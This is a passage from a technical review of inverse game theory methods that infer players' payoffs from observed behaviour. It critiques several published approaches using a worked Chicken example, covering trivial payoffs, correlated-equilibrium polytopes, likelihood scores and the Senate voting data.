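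In the price game, the version with prior knowledge has an average parameter error of 0.663, compared with 0.979 for the best baseline. This error is the distance between the normalized estimated and true vectors. For vectors of length 1, these distances correspond to angles of about 39 and 59 degrees. In the quantity game, the parameter errors are 0.562 and 1.089, and the errors in predicted quantities are 1.245 and 3.203. The version without prior knowledge also beats every baseline in both games, so the improvement does not come from the priors alone.

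The parameter errors arise partly because the data cannot determine every parameter. In the price game, equilibrium prices are straight-line functions of $s$ as long as no price is at a limit. The observations, however many there are, then give only two independent equations for each firm's four parameters. Setting one parameter to 1 still leaves another undetermined, such as the effect of a firm's own price on its demand.

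In the quantity game, a firm's profit depends on the base price $b$ and its unit cost $c_i$ only through $b - c_i$. The average values in the simulation are 50 for $b$ and 15 for each cost. The smallest parameters with the same profits are 26.25 for $b$ and −8.75 for each cost, which would mean the firms were paid to produce. These parameters give every firm the same incentives, but their error on the paper's measure would be about 0.94. Prior knowledge that costs are positive would reduce this error without improving any prediction.

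Prediction errors are a better test. In the price game they average about 2.69, which is large for data without noise, given that the two firms charge 3.2 and 3.5 at the average parameter values. A few games with very high prices may account for much of the error. But when prices are inside their range, any consistent parameters with a unique equilibrium would predict them exactly, so the method is probably returning inconsistent parameters, perhaps because of lopsided ranges like the one from 0 to 4.

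The traffic experiment uses the road network of Sioux Falls, with 24 junctions and 76 links. The unknowns are the parameters that relate each link's delay to its traffic. Both versions clearly beat a random vector, but that is a weak baseline, and neither of the other baselines can handle a problem of this size. Even with only two traffic levels per link, there would be $2^{76}$ combinations to check. The loss function helps most on large problems. By the researchers' count, the method of Bertsimas and colleagues needs more than 120,000 constraints for four players and 500 observations.

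### Suboptimality loss

Feik and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind the incenter method for games, drop the term $\lVert h\rVert$. Their suboptimality loss is the players' total regret, meaning what each could have gained by switching to its best action:

$$\ell_{\text{sub}}(\theta) = \sum_i \max_{x_i}\big[U_i(x_i, \hat x_{-i}) - U_i(\hat x)\big],$$

where $\hat x_{-i}$ stands for the other players' observed actions. Zero payoffs always minimize this loss, so it needs a normalization. In their single-agent tests of the same kind of loss, Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues require the largest absolute value in the cost vector to be 1. That constraint is not convex, so they solve a separate linear program for each entry and each sign.

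The normalization that Feik et al. suggest, with non-negative parameters that sum to 1, keeps the problem convex but doesn't exclude trivial payoffs in their own test case. The parameters there include a market's base price and each firm's unit cost. In a market with three firms, the base price and the three costs can be 1/4 each, with every other parameter zero, except for a few that the model requires to be positive but that can be arbitrarily small. If we ignore those few, the parameters sum to 1, but every firm earns $\tfrac14 x - \tfrac14 x = 0$ whatever quantity $x$ it produces. On noisy data the true parameters have a positive loss, so these trivial ones have a lower loss. The good results in the experiments must therefore depend on something else, such as a tighter restriction or an algorithm that stops before it reaches the minimum.

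Feik and colleagues compare their suboptimality loss with the plain variational-inequality loss, not with the incenter. Without noise, both methods predict new equilibria almost perfectly. Once the noise exceeds about 5% of the size of the observed actions, the error rises sharply with the variational-inequality loss but slowly with the suboptimality loss. When the data are noisy, adding observations makes predictions worse with the variational-inequality loss and better with the suboptimality loss.

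They attribute the failure to flattening. The variational-inequality method can reduce its loss by making the payoffs less sensitive to the players' actions, which brings the payoffs closer to trivial ones. A small calculation shows why flattening reduces regret less. Suppose a firm's payoff has curvature $\kappa$ and noise moves its observed action a distance $\varepsilon$ from the best one. The slope there is $\kappa\varepsilon$. The variational inequality multiplies this slope by the distance $D$ to the far end of the range, which gives $\kappa\varepsilon D$. The firm's actual regret is only $\kappa\varepsilon^2/2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $D = 0.5$, the first loss is 20 times the second, so reducing $\kappa$ by a given amount lowers the first loss 20 times as much.

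This advantage depends on each player's payoff being curved in its own action. Feik and colleagues prove that the two losses are identical when each payoff is linear in that action. In Chicken, a driver chooses a probability of yielding and the expected payoff is linear in that probability, so suboptimality loss offers no extra protection against trivial payoffs.

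## Building payoffs from known features: Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell

An analyst often knows which aspects of an outcome could matter to the players. For a driver's trip home, these might be its duration, distance and fuel cost. Waugh and colleagues build payoffs from such features. All-zero payoffs remain possible, and the choice of features determines whether other trivial payoffs do too. But Waugh and colleagues mainly want to forecast behavior, and their method does this without choosing payoffs, so the all-zero payoffs are harmless.

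### When zero weights are the only trivial ones

Let $\phi(a,s)$ be the list of features that a player experiences when it takes action $a$ and the others take $s$. The payoff is a weighted sum,

$$u(a,s) = w\cdot\phi(a,s),$$

and the analyst has to find the weights $w$. Waugh and colleagues assume that all players share the same weights. An analyst who wants separate weights can give each player its own copy of the features.

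Zero weights give the zero table. To see whether other weights are trivial as well, consider what a player gains by switching from $a$ to $a'$:

$$w\cdot\big[\phi(a',s)-\phi(a,s)\big].$$

The payoffs are trivial if this gain is zero for every pair of actions and every $s$. Zero weights are the only trivial ones exactly when different weights always produce different gains. If two different weight vectors produce the same gains, their difference is a non-zero vector that produces only zero gains. Conversely, adding a non-zero trivial vector to any weights leaves every gain unchanged.

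This condition fails if there are more features than independent gains. A player with $m$ actions, whose opponents have $M$ combinations of actions, has only $(m-1)M$ independent gains, so the limit for a driver in Chicken is two features.

When the condition holds, requiring the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1 excludes all trivial payoffs, although the same rule allows constant payoffs in a graphical game. Degenerate payoffs are still possible.

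### Features in the Chicken example

Take the two features from the incenter calculation, winning (daring while the other yields) and crashing. The payoffs are then $a = b = 0$, $c = w_{\text{won}}$ and $d = w_{\text{crash}}$, so

$$x = -w_{\text{won}}, \qquad y = -w_{\text{crash}}.$$

Different weights give different values of $x$ and $y$, so the condition holds. These two features can produce every combination of incentives that a full payoff table can, and the independent-play prediction still ranges from 1/2 to 1.

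A third feature, "the other driver yielded", would be trivial at any weight, because a driver cannot control whether the other yields. Equilibrium play therefore cannot reveal the 4 in Aumann's payoffs, which equal 2, plus 4 if the other driver yields, plus 1 for winning, minus 2 for crashing.

Using fewer features can be worse. With the crash feature alone, $x$ is always 0, and a weight fits the data exactly when $w_{\text{crash}} \le 0$. The condition on features holds, but every non-zero solution is degenerate, and the prediction is 1 however much the drivers dislike crashing. With the winning feature alone, only a weight of zero fits the data.

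An analyst could also combine the two features into a single score that adds 1 for a win and subtracts $n$ for a crash. For any $n$ of at least 1, any non-negative weight on this score is consistent with the data. Every positive weight gives the same prediction, $n/(n+1)$, so the analyst fixes the prediction by choosing $n$, before seeing how anyone drives.

### Comparing regret under all weights

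Recovering a single payoff table can lead to bad forecasts even when that table is not trivial. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* with two players who each choose between two actions. Both get 1 if they both choose the first action, 2 if they both choose the second, and nothing otherwise. The analyst sees them choose the first action every time. A table that gives each player 1 for matching on either action fits this behavior, and under that table, both players choosing by coin toss is also an equilibrium. Under the true payoffs it is not, because a player facing a coin-tosser prefers the second action.

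Waugh and colleagues avoid this by considering all weights at once. Let $p$ be the observed joint play and $q$ the forecast. For a deviation $f$, such as daring whenever the signal says Yield, let $r_f(p)$ be the average change in the player's features. The player's regret for that deviation is $w\cdot r_f(p)$. The forecast must satisfy

$$\max_f\; w\cdot r_f(q) \;\le\; \max_g\; w\cdot r_g(p) \quad\text{for every allowed } w.$$

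Waugh and colleagues call this condition strong rationality. It requires the largest gain from deviating to be no larger under the forecast than under the observed play, whatever the players' weights are. Neither gain can be negative, because the deviations include changing nothing. If the condition failed for some allowed weights, players with those weights could have a stronger reason to deviate from the forecast than from what they actually did.

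With zero weights, or any other trivial weights, the inequality becomes $0 \le 0$, which every forecast satisfies. Trivial payoffs are a problem for methods that choose a single payoff table, because those methods can select them. In this method they only add a requirement that is always met.

The units of the features don't matter either, because counting a crash as ten units multiplies the crash component by ten on both sides. The units do change the answer of the incenter method.

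### The inverse correlated equilibrium polytope

The condition covers infinitely many weights, but Waugh and colleagues reduce it to a finite list of linear constraints. Think of each $r_g(p)$ as a point in a space with one dimension per feature. The point $r_f(q)$ satisfies the inequality in every direction $w$ exactly when it lies in the convex hull of the observed points, which means that it is a weighted average of them. So for each deviation $f$ there must be non-negative numbers $\eta_f(g)$ that sum to 1 and satisfy

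$$r_f(q) = \sum_g \eta_f(g)\, r_g(p).$$

The forecasts $q$ that meet these constraints form the inverse correlated equilibrium (ICE) polytope. If the analyst knows that all weights are non-negative, the equals sign becomes $\le$ for each feature, which allows more forecasts. Other convex sets of weights that include zero lead to similar constraints.

The observed play always lies in the polytope, so the program has a solution even when no non-trivial weights make that play an equilibrium. When such weights exist, the observed regret under each of them is zero, so the forecast must be an equilibrium under every payoff in the consistent set.

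This is a strong requirement in the Chicken example. With the winning and crash features and no restriction on signs, the observed points are (1/3, 1/3) for switching from Yield to Dare, (−1/3, 0) for switching from Dare to Yield, and (0, 0) for changing nothing. These points form a triangle, and a forecast with any crashes would put a point outside it. Staying inside the triangle also limits each of the other three outcomes to a probability of at most 1/3. Since those probabilities must sum to 1, the forecast must match the data exactly. Tang and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. If payoffs can be any function of the outcome and players can deviate in any way, a forecast that has no more regret than the observed play, whatever the payoffs, must match that play.

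Suppose the analyst assumes that drivers don't dislike winning and don't like crashing. The forecast still cannot include crashes, but joint yielding only has to be no more likely than each of the two outcomes in which one driver dares and the other yields.

Neither version gives an independent-play prediction, because no single probability of yielding is right for all the payoffs in the consistent set.

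Tang and colleagues show that games played over many steps add another difficulty. In one of their examples, a copy of an expert coordinator gives the same recommendations as the expert in every situation that obedient players reach, so observed play in which nobody deviates cannot be used to tell the two apart. After a deviation, the expert's recommendations make deviating worthless, but the copy's do not, and over $H$ steps a player can gain $H-2$ by ignoring the copy's recommendations.

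### Choosing a forecast by maximum entropy

The polytope usually contains many forecasts, and Waugh and colleagues choose the one whose outcome probabilities have the greatest entropy. Kuleshov and Schrijvers also suggest maximizing entropy, but over payoff values, which leads to constant payoffs. Waugh and colleagues' forecast has the smallest worst-case log loss of any forecast in the polytope. Log loss is lower, and therefore better, when a forecast gave more probability to what happened.

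The forecast has the form

$$q(o) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(-\sum_f \theta_f\cdot r_f(o)\Big),$$

where $o$ is an outcome, $r_f(o)$ is the change in features if a player deviates from it, and $\theta_f$ is a vector of weights for the deviation $f$. Outcomes from which a player would gain by deviating get a low probability. If every $\theta_f$ is zero, all outcomes are equally likely.

In the early workshop paper *Inverse Correlated Equilibrium for Matrix Games*, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell test the idea on their own version of Chicken. A driver gets 1 for going while the other stops, 0 for stopping and −10 for a crash. In the data, one driver goes alone 60% of the time and the other 40%. The only feature the paper uses is the true payoff. The forecast is that each driver goes alone 33.3% of the time, both stop 29.7% of the time and they crash 3.7% of the time.

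Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell describe this forecast as a correlated equilibrium, but the printed numbers narrowly fail to satisfy the equilibrium conditions. A driver told to go would crash one time in ten, and that risk outweighs the benefit of going. Solving the program exactly gives a crash rate of 3.3%.

The table applies the method to Aumann's version of the game, with the signs of the weights known in advance.

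| Features | Non-trivial payoffs that fit | Independent-play prediction from those payoffs | Crashes in the maximum-entropy forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won and crashed | the whole consistent set | 1/2 to 1 | 0% |
| Crashed | the edge $x = 0$ | 1 | 0% |
| Won | none | none | 25% |
| Aumann's payoff | the true incentives, up to scale | 2/3 | 15% |

Knowing the true payoffs makes the forecast worse here. The program uses only the average gains in each feature from the data, and when the true payoff is the only feature, an occasional crash is compatible with equilibrium. When crashing is a separate feature, the allowed weights include those of a driver who cares only about avoiding crashes. This driver has no regret in the observed play but would have regret after any crash, so the forecast cannot include crashes.

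### In what sense the method recovers preferences

Waugh and colleagues interpret the vectors $\theta_f$ as preferences, but there is one vector for each deviation. In the 2011 version of their paper, they suggest averaging the vectors into a single estimate. They let the forecast violate the constraints at a penalty of $C$ per unit, which limits the total size of the vectors to $C$. They then give each vector a probability equal to its size divided by $C$ and assign any remaining probability to the zero vector.

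The scale of this estimate means little because it depends on $C$. Once $C$ is large enough that the forecast violates nothing, raising it further doesn't change the forecast or the vectors $\theta_f$, but doubling it halves the probability of each vector and so halves the estimated weights.

The direction can be misleading too. In the Chicken example with both features and known signs, the weight on winning is zero for every deviation, while the weight on crashing grows without limit unless the analyst bounds it. This happens because a forecast of one third for each outcome without a crash differs from the uniform forecast only in ruling out crashes. An analyst who read the weights as payoffs would get $x = 0$ and a prediction of 1, the same degenerate answer as with the crash feature alone. The weights measure how far the constraints move the forecast from uniform, and in these data a driver's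 wish to win doesn't affect that.

### Experiments with drivers and hotel chains

Waugh and colleagues first test their method on a simulated game in which seven drivers each choose one of four routes home, giving 16,384 possible outcomes. The features are total time, distance, fuel use and time spent standing still. The simulated drivers care mostly about time and a little about fuel. Their joint play is approximately the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff.

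The ICE forecast comes close to its best performance after 16 observations. A forecast based on the observed frequency of each outcome needs about 10,000 observations to overtake it, and eventually does so because the ICE constraints contain no information about how the drivers select one equilibrium from many. Logistic regression and a model that treats each driver as a lone decision maker do better than the observed frequencies on small samples but never beat the ICE forecast.

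Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell then change the game and predict behavior in the new version without observing anyone play it. They assume that preferences that cause little regret in the old game also cause little in the new one, and they penalize violations of this assumption.

| Change to the game | Log loss, logistic regression | Log loss, ICE |
|---|---|---|
| A new road | 4.177 | 3.093 |
| An eighth driver | 4.060 | 3.477 |
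| Drivers care more about fuel | 3.498 | 3.137 |
| Roadworks on the main road | 3.345 | 2.965 |

The true behavior has a loss of about 2.7, so the ICE forecasts are close to the best possible. However, Waugh and colleagues report a loss of about 6.8 for a uniform forecast in all four games, which is puzzling because the loss of a uniform forecast over 16,384 outcomes should be 14 bits. The comparison between the two methods still holds if they calculated both losses in the same way.

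A second experiment uses 30,000 observations of students who repeatedly decided whether to enter a market. With the game's true expected payoff as the only feature, the ICE forecast beats logistic regression at every sample size. After the researchers add features that summarize earlier rounds, logistic regression does better on small samples and the gap between the methods narrows.

In their third experiment, Waugh and colleagues use Suzuki's data on Texas hotels. Six chains decide each quarter whether to open a hotel, close one or do nothing, which gives 729 possible outcomes. The data cover 40 counties over 15 years, with 2,205 observations. In more than 80% of them no chain acts, and in about 17% exactly one does.

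Each feature is a property of the county, such as its population or building regulations, multiplied by the chain's share of the county's hotels. The condition on features therefore fails within any single county, because two sets of weights that give the county the same total value also give each chain the same gains, even if the weights on population and regulation differ. Distinguishing between such sets of weights requires comparing different counties.

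The table shows how much each method reduces log loss compared with a forecast from observed frequencies.

| Method | All observations | Only quarters in which a chain acts |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Each chain as a lone decision maker | 4.3% | 4.1% |
| ICE | 6.3% | 6.3% |

The three methods forecast equally well whether any chain will act. ICE's advantage comes from forecasting which chain will act, where competition between the chains should matter most.

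This is good evidence that gains from deviating help to predict behavior, but it is not a direct test of the polytope. For the hotel data, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell require the forecast to match the observed gain from each deviation and the average features of each player, which is stricter than requiring only that the forecast have no more regret than the observed behavior. They also use the same weights for all six chains and acknowledge that this wrongly treats the chains as identical. All three experiments judge the method by its forecasts, so the results don't show whether its weights resemble what the players wanted.

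### Parametric payoffs: Goktas and colleagues

Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, return to finding payoffs. They too start from the problem of zero payoffs, and they address it by assuming a formula for each player's payoff and searching only for its parameters, within a set $\Theta$. They choose the parameters that minimize the players' total regret, the same loss that Feik and colleagues use. We can think of this as a contest between someone who picks parameters to explain the play and an opponent who picks deviations to refute the explanation.

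Their main result is that the solutions are exactly the parameters that make the observed play a Nash equilibrium, provided such parameters exist. If payoffs are also smooth and concave in each player's own action, and regret is convex in the parameters, a simple gradient method brings total regret within $\varepsilon$ of zero in a number of steps proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. They prove a similar guarantee for games that move through many states, where the number of steps grows as $1/\varepsilon^{10}$.

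These assumptions do not exclude constant payoffs. The set $\Theta$ must be non-empty, bounded, closed and convex, and a set that contains zero can meet all of these conditions. Goktas and colleagues say that their theory covers ordinary games with finitely many actions. If $\Theta$ contains all payoff tables with entries between −1 and 1, every constant table in that range is a solution, so a search that starts from zero stops there.

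Starting the search elsewhere can lead to degenerate payoffs. In the Chicken example, suppose it starts with a weight of 1 on winning and 0 on crashing. With these weights, a driver who sees the signal for Yield would rather dare. Small steps that reduce this regret lower both weights by the same amount, until they reach 1/2 and −1/2 and the regret is zero. This point is on the edge $x + y = 0$, where the prediction is 1/2.

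Constant payoffs are impossible in the games that Goktas and colleagues use to test whether their method recovers the true parameters, because each payoff formula contains a term without unknown parameters. In their Fisher markets, buyers with fixed budgets buy goods from a seller who sets the prices. The 2025 version of *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* gives the payoff as

$$\sum_i b_i \log u_i(x_i,t_i) + \sum_j p_j\Big(1-\sum_i x_{ij}\Big),$$

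which the buyers maximize and the seller minimizes. Here $b_i$ is a buyer's budget, $t_i$ describes its tastes, $x_{ij}$ is how much it buys of good $j$, and $p_j$ is the price. The second sum has no unknown parameters. If all budgets were zero, buyers would want to buy nothing, which contradicts the observed purchases. In the other two test games, firms compete on quantity or price, and the only unknown is their production cost.

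The researchers generate 500 examples of each game. The table shows how often they recover the true parameters in the Fisher markets, for three kinds of utility.

| Unknown parameters | Linear | Leontief | Cobb-Douglas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets | 100% | 36.8% | 100% |
| Budgets and tastes | 12% | 1% | 99.6% |

For the firms, they recover the cost in 95.2% of the quantity games and 78% of the price games.

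These percentages are a poor measure of how much can be inferred from the observed play. In a competitive equilibrium of these markets, buyers spend their whole budget, so an analyst who sees prices and purchases can calculate the budgets directly. The low figure for budgets in Leontief markets, where buyers want goods in fixed proportions, is therefore a failure of the algorithm. But with linear utility, no algorithm can recover the scale of a buyer's tastes from the data, because doubling them all only adds a constant to the payoff.

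The figure of 99.6% for Cobb-Douglas markets is harder to interpret. With Cobb-Douglas utility, the printed formula depends on budgets and tastes only through their products, so doubling a buyer's budget and halving its tastes gives the same result. Separating them requires another normalization or outside information. The algorithm had outside information, because the researchers stopped it when its parameters came close enough to the true ones. This stopping rule can't be used in real applications, where the true parameters are unknown.

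Goktas and colleagues also fit a market model to hourly electricity prices in Spain. They look for parameters and equilibrium behavior that together reproduce the data, and report a mean squared error half that of ARIMA, a standard time-series method. There is some doubt about this comparison because, according to the printed dates, the training data run to December 2018 and the test data start in January 2018.

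Payoffs that reproduce the data can still be trivial. The fitting procedure penalizes differences from the observed data and regret in the fitted behavior. Every behavior has zero regret under constant payoffs, so if the parameters allow such payoffs, the analyst can copy the observed behavior and make both penalties zero.

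## Judging payoffs by likelihood, so that permissive payoffs score badly

Constant payoffs allow any play and predict none in particular, so they score badly when the analyst judges payoffs by how probable they make the data. *Learning the Structure and Parameters of Large-Population Graphical Games from Behavioral Data* (Honorio and Ortiz, 2012) uses this idea to learn how members of a large group, such as the United States Senate, influence one another's choices. The paper's score rules out constant payoffs, but in the Chicken example it is highest for degenerate payoffs.

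### Influence games and their likelihood

In a linear influence game, each of $n$ players chooses $+1$ or $-1$, for instance Yes or No. If $a_i$ is player $i$'s action, its payoff is

$$u_i = a_i\Big(\sum_{j \ne i} w_{ij}\,a_j - b_i\Big).$$

A positive weight $w_{ij}$ gives player $i$ a reason to match $j$'s action, and a negative weight gives it a reason to do the opposite. The threshold $b_i$ measures how strongly player $i$ favours $-1$ regardless of what the others do. A player's payoffs from its two actions always sum to zero, as in the normalization of Candogan and colleagues, so they are trivial only if the player's weights and threshold are all zero. Chicken is a small influence game, since one weight and one threshold can produce any $x$ and $y$.

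With all weights and thresholds at zero, every one of the $2^n$ outcomes is an equilibrium, and the game fits any data. Honorio and Ortiz therefore add an assumption about where observations come from. With probability $q$, an observation is one of the game's pure Nash equilibria, in which nobody randomizes, and all of these are equally likely. Otherwise it is one of the remaining outcomes, again with equal chances. Let $\pi$ be the share of all possible outcomes that are equilibria, and $\hat\pi$ the share of the observations that are. The average log-likelihood per observation is then

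$$\hat\pi \log\frac{q}{\pi} + (1-\hat\pi)\log\frac{1-q}{1-\pi} - n\log 2 .$$

The best $q$ is $\hat\pi$, except when every observation is an equilibrium, in which case $q$ is set slightly below 1, at $1 - 1/(2m)$ for $m$ observations. $q$ must also exceed $\pi$, which makes each equilibrium more likely than any non-equilibrium outcome. A game therefore beats random guessing only if its equilibria are more common in the data than among all possible outcomes.

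Honorio and Ortiz call a game trivial if either all outcomes or none are pure equilibria. Their model makes all outcomes equally likely in both kinds of trivial game, which gives a score of $-n\log 2$. No game that meets their conditions scores lower. All outcomes are equilibria exactly when every player has trivial payoffs. Games with no pure equilibrium include matching pennies, where one player wants the coins to match and the other wants them to differ. Both players have strong incentives, but these don't affect the probabilities the model assigns.

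### Scores in the Chicken example

Two drivers have four possible outcomes, so constant payoffs score $-\log 4 = -1.386$ per encounter, in natural logarithms. True Chicken has two pure equilibria, in each of which exactly one driver dares. They cover two thirds of the data, so $q = 2/3$. The model gives each of them a probability of 1/3 and splits the remaining third evenly between joint yielding and a crash. The score is

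$$\tfrac23\log\tfrac13 + \tfrac13\log\tfrac16 = -1.330 .$$

If $x = 0$ and $y > 0$, a driver whose opponent yields is indifferent, so joint yielding also becomes an equilibrium. The pure equilibria are now exactly the three observed outcomes. As $q$ approaches 1, the score approaches $-\log 3 = -1.099$, the highest any model can reach on these data.

| Incentives of both drivers | Pure equilibria | Share of data covered | Log-likelihood |
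|---|---|---|---|
| $x = y = 0$ (trivial) | all four outcomes | 1 | −1.386 |
| $x > 0$, $y > 0$ (yielding is always better) | both yield | 1/3 | −1.369 |
| $x < 0$, $y > 0$ (Chicken) | exactly one driver dares | 2/3 | −1.330 |
| $x = 0$, $y > 0$ (degenerate) | the three observed outcomes | 1 | −1.099 |

The degenerate payoffs have the higher likelihood, yet their prediction for independent play is 1 instead of the true 2/3. More data make the mistake worse. After 100 encounters in the same proportions, the likelihood of the degenerate payoffs is several billion times that of the true ones.

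The score also depends only on which outcomes are equilibria. Every pair of a negative $x$ and a positive $y$ scores −1.330, so even an analyst who knew that the game was Chicken would learn nothing from the score about the independent-play prediction, which could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The score also doesn't exclude trivial payoffs for a single player. If the row driver's payoffs are constant and the column driver has $x = 0$ and $y > 0$, the equilibria are still the three observed outcomes and the score is still −1.099. The likelihood penalizes a game for allowing too many outcomes, and the column driver's preferences are enough to exclude the crash.

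### Where the preference for indifference comes from

The true payoffs score worse because of the two assumptions about equilibria. The traffic light produces joint yielding as part of a correlated equilibrium, but joint yielding is not a pure Nash equilibrium of Chicken, so the model treats it as noise. Because noise is equally likely to produce any outcome outside the equilibrium set, the model also predicts a crash in one encounter out of six, and none occur. Payoffs that make the drivers indifferent avoid this error. If the two outcomes with one daring driver stayed equally common and nobody crashed, true Chicken would score higher only if joint yielding fell below about 14% of encounters.

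A different noise model doesn't necessarily help. Honorio and Ortiz also discuss one in which the players start from an equilibrium and each independently switches action with some probability. In Chicken, these switches make both players yield as often as they make them crash, so if the equilibria are equally likely, the best score for the true payoffs is still −1.330.

A more general version allows some equilibria to be more likely than others, and likewise for outcomes outside the equilibrium set. True Chicken can then match the data exactly and reach a score of −1.099. But so can constant payoffs, because the analyst can assign the observed frequencies to the four equilibria. The assumption of equal chances made constant payoffs score badly, so an analyst who drops it completely has to find another way to exclude them.

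### Requiring strict equilibria as well

Ghoshal and Honorio (2016), in *From Behavior to Sparse Graphical Games*, keep the assumption of equal chances and add that every player must have a strictly positive payoff at every equilibrium. In an influence game, a player's payoff is half of what it would lose by switching, so this condition means that every player would be worse off if it switched. They call this their most crucial condition. Without it, an arbitrarily small error in the estimated weights could turn an equilibrium into a non-equilibrium, and no finite sample could guarantee the right set of equilibria.

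The condition excludes $x = 0$, because each driver's payoff from joint yielding would then be zero. It also limits equilibria to at most half of all outcomes, because two outcomes that differ only in one player's action cannot both be strict equilibria. That player would have to prefer each action to the other. In the Chicken example, the true pair of equilibria now has the highest score. Combining likelihood with a margin therefore recovers the signs of $x$ and $y$, but not their ratio.

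*Learning Graphical Games from Behavioral Data* (Ghoshal and Honorio, 2017) replaces equal chances with the weaker assumption that every equilibrium is more likely than every other outcome. If each player has at most $k$ neighbours, the number of observations needed to recover the equilibria grows only as $k^2 \log n$. But this guarantee does not apply to the drivers' game. Joint yielding is as common as the two true equilibria and more common than a crash, so under this assumption it would also have to be an equilibrium, but strictness allows only two.

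### From likelihood back to margins

The likelihood depends on the number of equilibria, and counting them in a large influence game is computationally intractable. For big groups, Honorio and Ortiz therefore drop $\pi$ and look for the game that makes as many observations as possible equilibria. Zero weights do this perfectly, so the original problem returns. They solve it by replacing the yes-or-no test with a smooth loss such as

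$$\log\big(1 + e^{-z}\big),$$

where $z$ is a player's payoff in the observed outcome. Zero weights give $z = 0$ and a loss of $\log 2$ every time, and larger margins lower the loss. This is logistic regression of each player's action on everyone else's. They prove that zero remains the best answer only in perfectly balanced data, where a player takes each action half of the time and agrees with every other player half of the time. In that case they set the threshold to 1 or −1 by hand.

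The argument for dropping $\pi$ is that influence games usually have few equilibria. Suppose that no player has all-zero weights and threshold, that the players' weights are independent random draws, and that any given outcome satisfies any given player with probability at most $\kappa$. The expected share of outcomes that are equilibria is then at most $\kappa^n$, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ the share is at most $\kappa^n/\delta$. If weights and thresholds are set to $+1$ or $-1$ by coin toss, $\kappa$ is at most 3/4. The bound on the expected share is then about $3 \times 10^{-13}$ with 100 players, but 56% with two, which is too high to justify ignoring permissiveness in a game like Chicken.

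Weights fitted to a single set of votes are not independent random draws, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. But most of the fitted games for 100 senators have only between 100,000 and a million equilibria out of $2^{100}$ possible votes, a share of less than $10^{-24}$. Dropping $\pi$ can still do harm. In a simulation, a method that kept $\pi$ came closer to the truth than the smooth losses did on some densely connected games where all influence is positive and usually only the two unanimous outcomes are equilibria.

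In the Chicken example, separate regressions for the two drivers give a degenerate answer. A driver yields half the time against a yielding opponent, so the regression sets $x = 0$. The driver always yields against a daring opponent, so $y$ grows without limit. Honorio and Ortiz add an L1 penalty on the influence weights, which makes $y$ finite but pushes $x$ slightly above zero. With the penalty weight of 0.0006 that they use for the full Senate, $x$ is 0.004 and $y$ is 14.0, so yielding is always better.

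The paper's preferred method fits all players together with the loss $\log(1 + \sum_i e^{-z_i})$, which depends mostly on the least satisfied player in each outcome. With the same penalty, it gives $x = -0.95$ and $y = 13.1$. These values produce a game of Chicken with the correct two equilibria and an independent-play prediction of 0.93. The joint method helps because it counts each observation of joint yielding once, even though both drivers would rather have dared.

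### Senate votes

Honorio and Ortiz test their methods on three sessions of the Senate, with 613 votes from 1995, 380 from 2001 and 215 from 2008. They count abstentions as No. Since they need the number of equilibria to calculate a likelihood, they use a sample of 20 senators, for whom random guessing would give a log-likelihood of $-20\log 2 = -13.9$ per vote. They divide the votes into thirds and rotate them between fitting the games, choosing the penalty and testing.

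The games fitted with smooth losses predict new votes better than Ising models, which are standard statistical models that have no payoffs and describe how pairs of votes tend to agree or disagree. The joint logistic method does best. These results support equilibrium sets as a description of voting, but they don't show that the weights measure real influence.

Honorio and Ortiz also fit games to all 100 senators for the years from 1989 to 2010. They find that influence is stronger within a party than between parties, and that influence between parties declines over time. These findings concern the weights, which the likelihood cannot determine. Honorio and Ortiz give three sets of weights for three players that all have the same two equilibria. In one set everyone influences everyone, and in another only one player has any influence. They prefer sparse games because people can interpret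 them more easily, and they say that votes alone could never validate the direct influences.

### Likelihood with correlated equilibria

In January 2026, Aguirre Salazar and colleagues proposed a likelihood method that allows for a shared signal, such as a traffic light. In Chicken and in coordination games with two players and two actions, the correlated equilibria form a polytope with five corners, whose positions depend only on each player's ratio of $|x|$ to $|y|$. The method treats the observed joint play as a weighted average of the corners and estimates the payoffs and the five weights together. The weights describe how the players select an equilibrium and need only be non-negative and sum to 1.

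This freedom removes the penalty on permissive payoffs. Five weights that sum to 1 have four free parameters, while the probabilities of four outcomes have only three. In the Chicken example, all payoffs in the consistent set with $x \ne 0$ can reproduce the data, so they tie for the best score, −1.099. These include the true payoffs, but also payoffs with any prediction from 1/2 up to just below 1. Constant payoffs would tie too if the researchers did not assume that $x$ and $y$ are non-zero. They describe this as assuming that no action is strictly dominated (always worse than another), but constant payoffs satisfy that condition.

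The second estimator assumes that each driver keeps responding, with some random error, to the other's last action. Constant payoffs lead to random play under this model, so they score −1.386 again. In the long run, though, the two drivers' choices in any one encounter are independent, so the model cannot represent drivers coordinated by a traffic light. Its best score on the Chicken data is −1.273, at which it predicts a crash in one encounter out of nine, and any payoffs that reach this score have $x > 0$, the wrong sign.

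Aguirre Salazar and colleagues compare both estimators with an inverse correlated equilibrium method. This method is the convex program that Bestick and colleagues proposed in 2013, not the polytope of Waugh and colleagues. The first test is a Chicken game with two features. One player's true weights on them are 0.3 and 0.7, and the other's are 0.4 and 0.6. The table shows the average absolute error in the weights.

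| Method | 500 encounters | 1,000 encounters | 2,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse correlated equilibrium | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.126 |
| Likelihood, correlated equilibrium | 0.133 | 0.114 | 0.084 |
| Likelihood, noisy responses | 0.155 | 0.433 | 0.131 |

Guessing 0.5 for every weight, without using the data, would give an error of 0.15. With 500 encounters, none of the methods does much better than this guess, and only the correlated-equilibrium estimator clearly improves with more data. Some of its remaining error may arise because different payoffs fit equally well, which more data would not change.

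The other tests use SUMO, a traffic simulator. Two cars approach a crossing at right angles, and each driver waits or goes. The features describe urgency, time pressure and the risk of a collision. When the data come from a correlated equilibrium of this game, the errors with 2,000 observations are 0.017 for the correlated-equilibrium estimator, 0.043 for the noisy-response estimator and 0.111 for the convex program. But one feature carries at least 90% of each driver's true weight, and putting all the weight on that feature would give an error of 0.02. The correlated-equilibrium estimator finds the dominant feature but may reveal little about the others.

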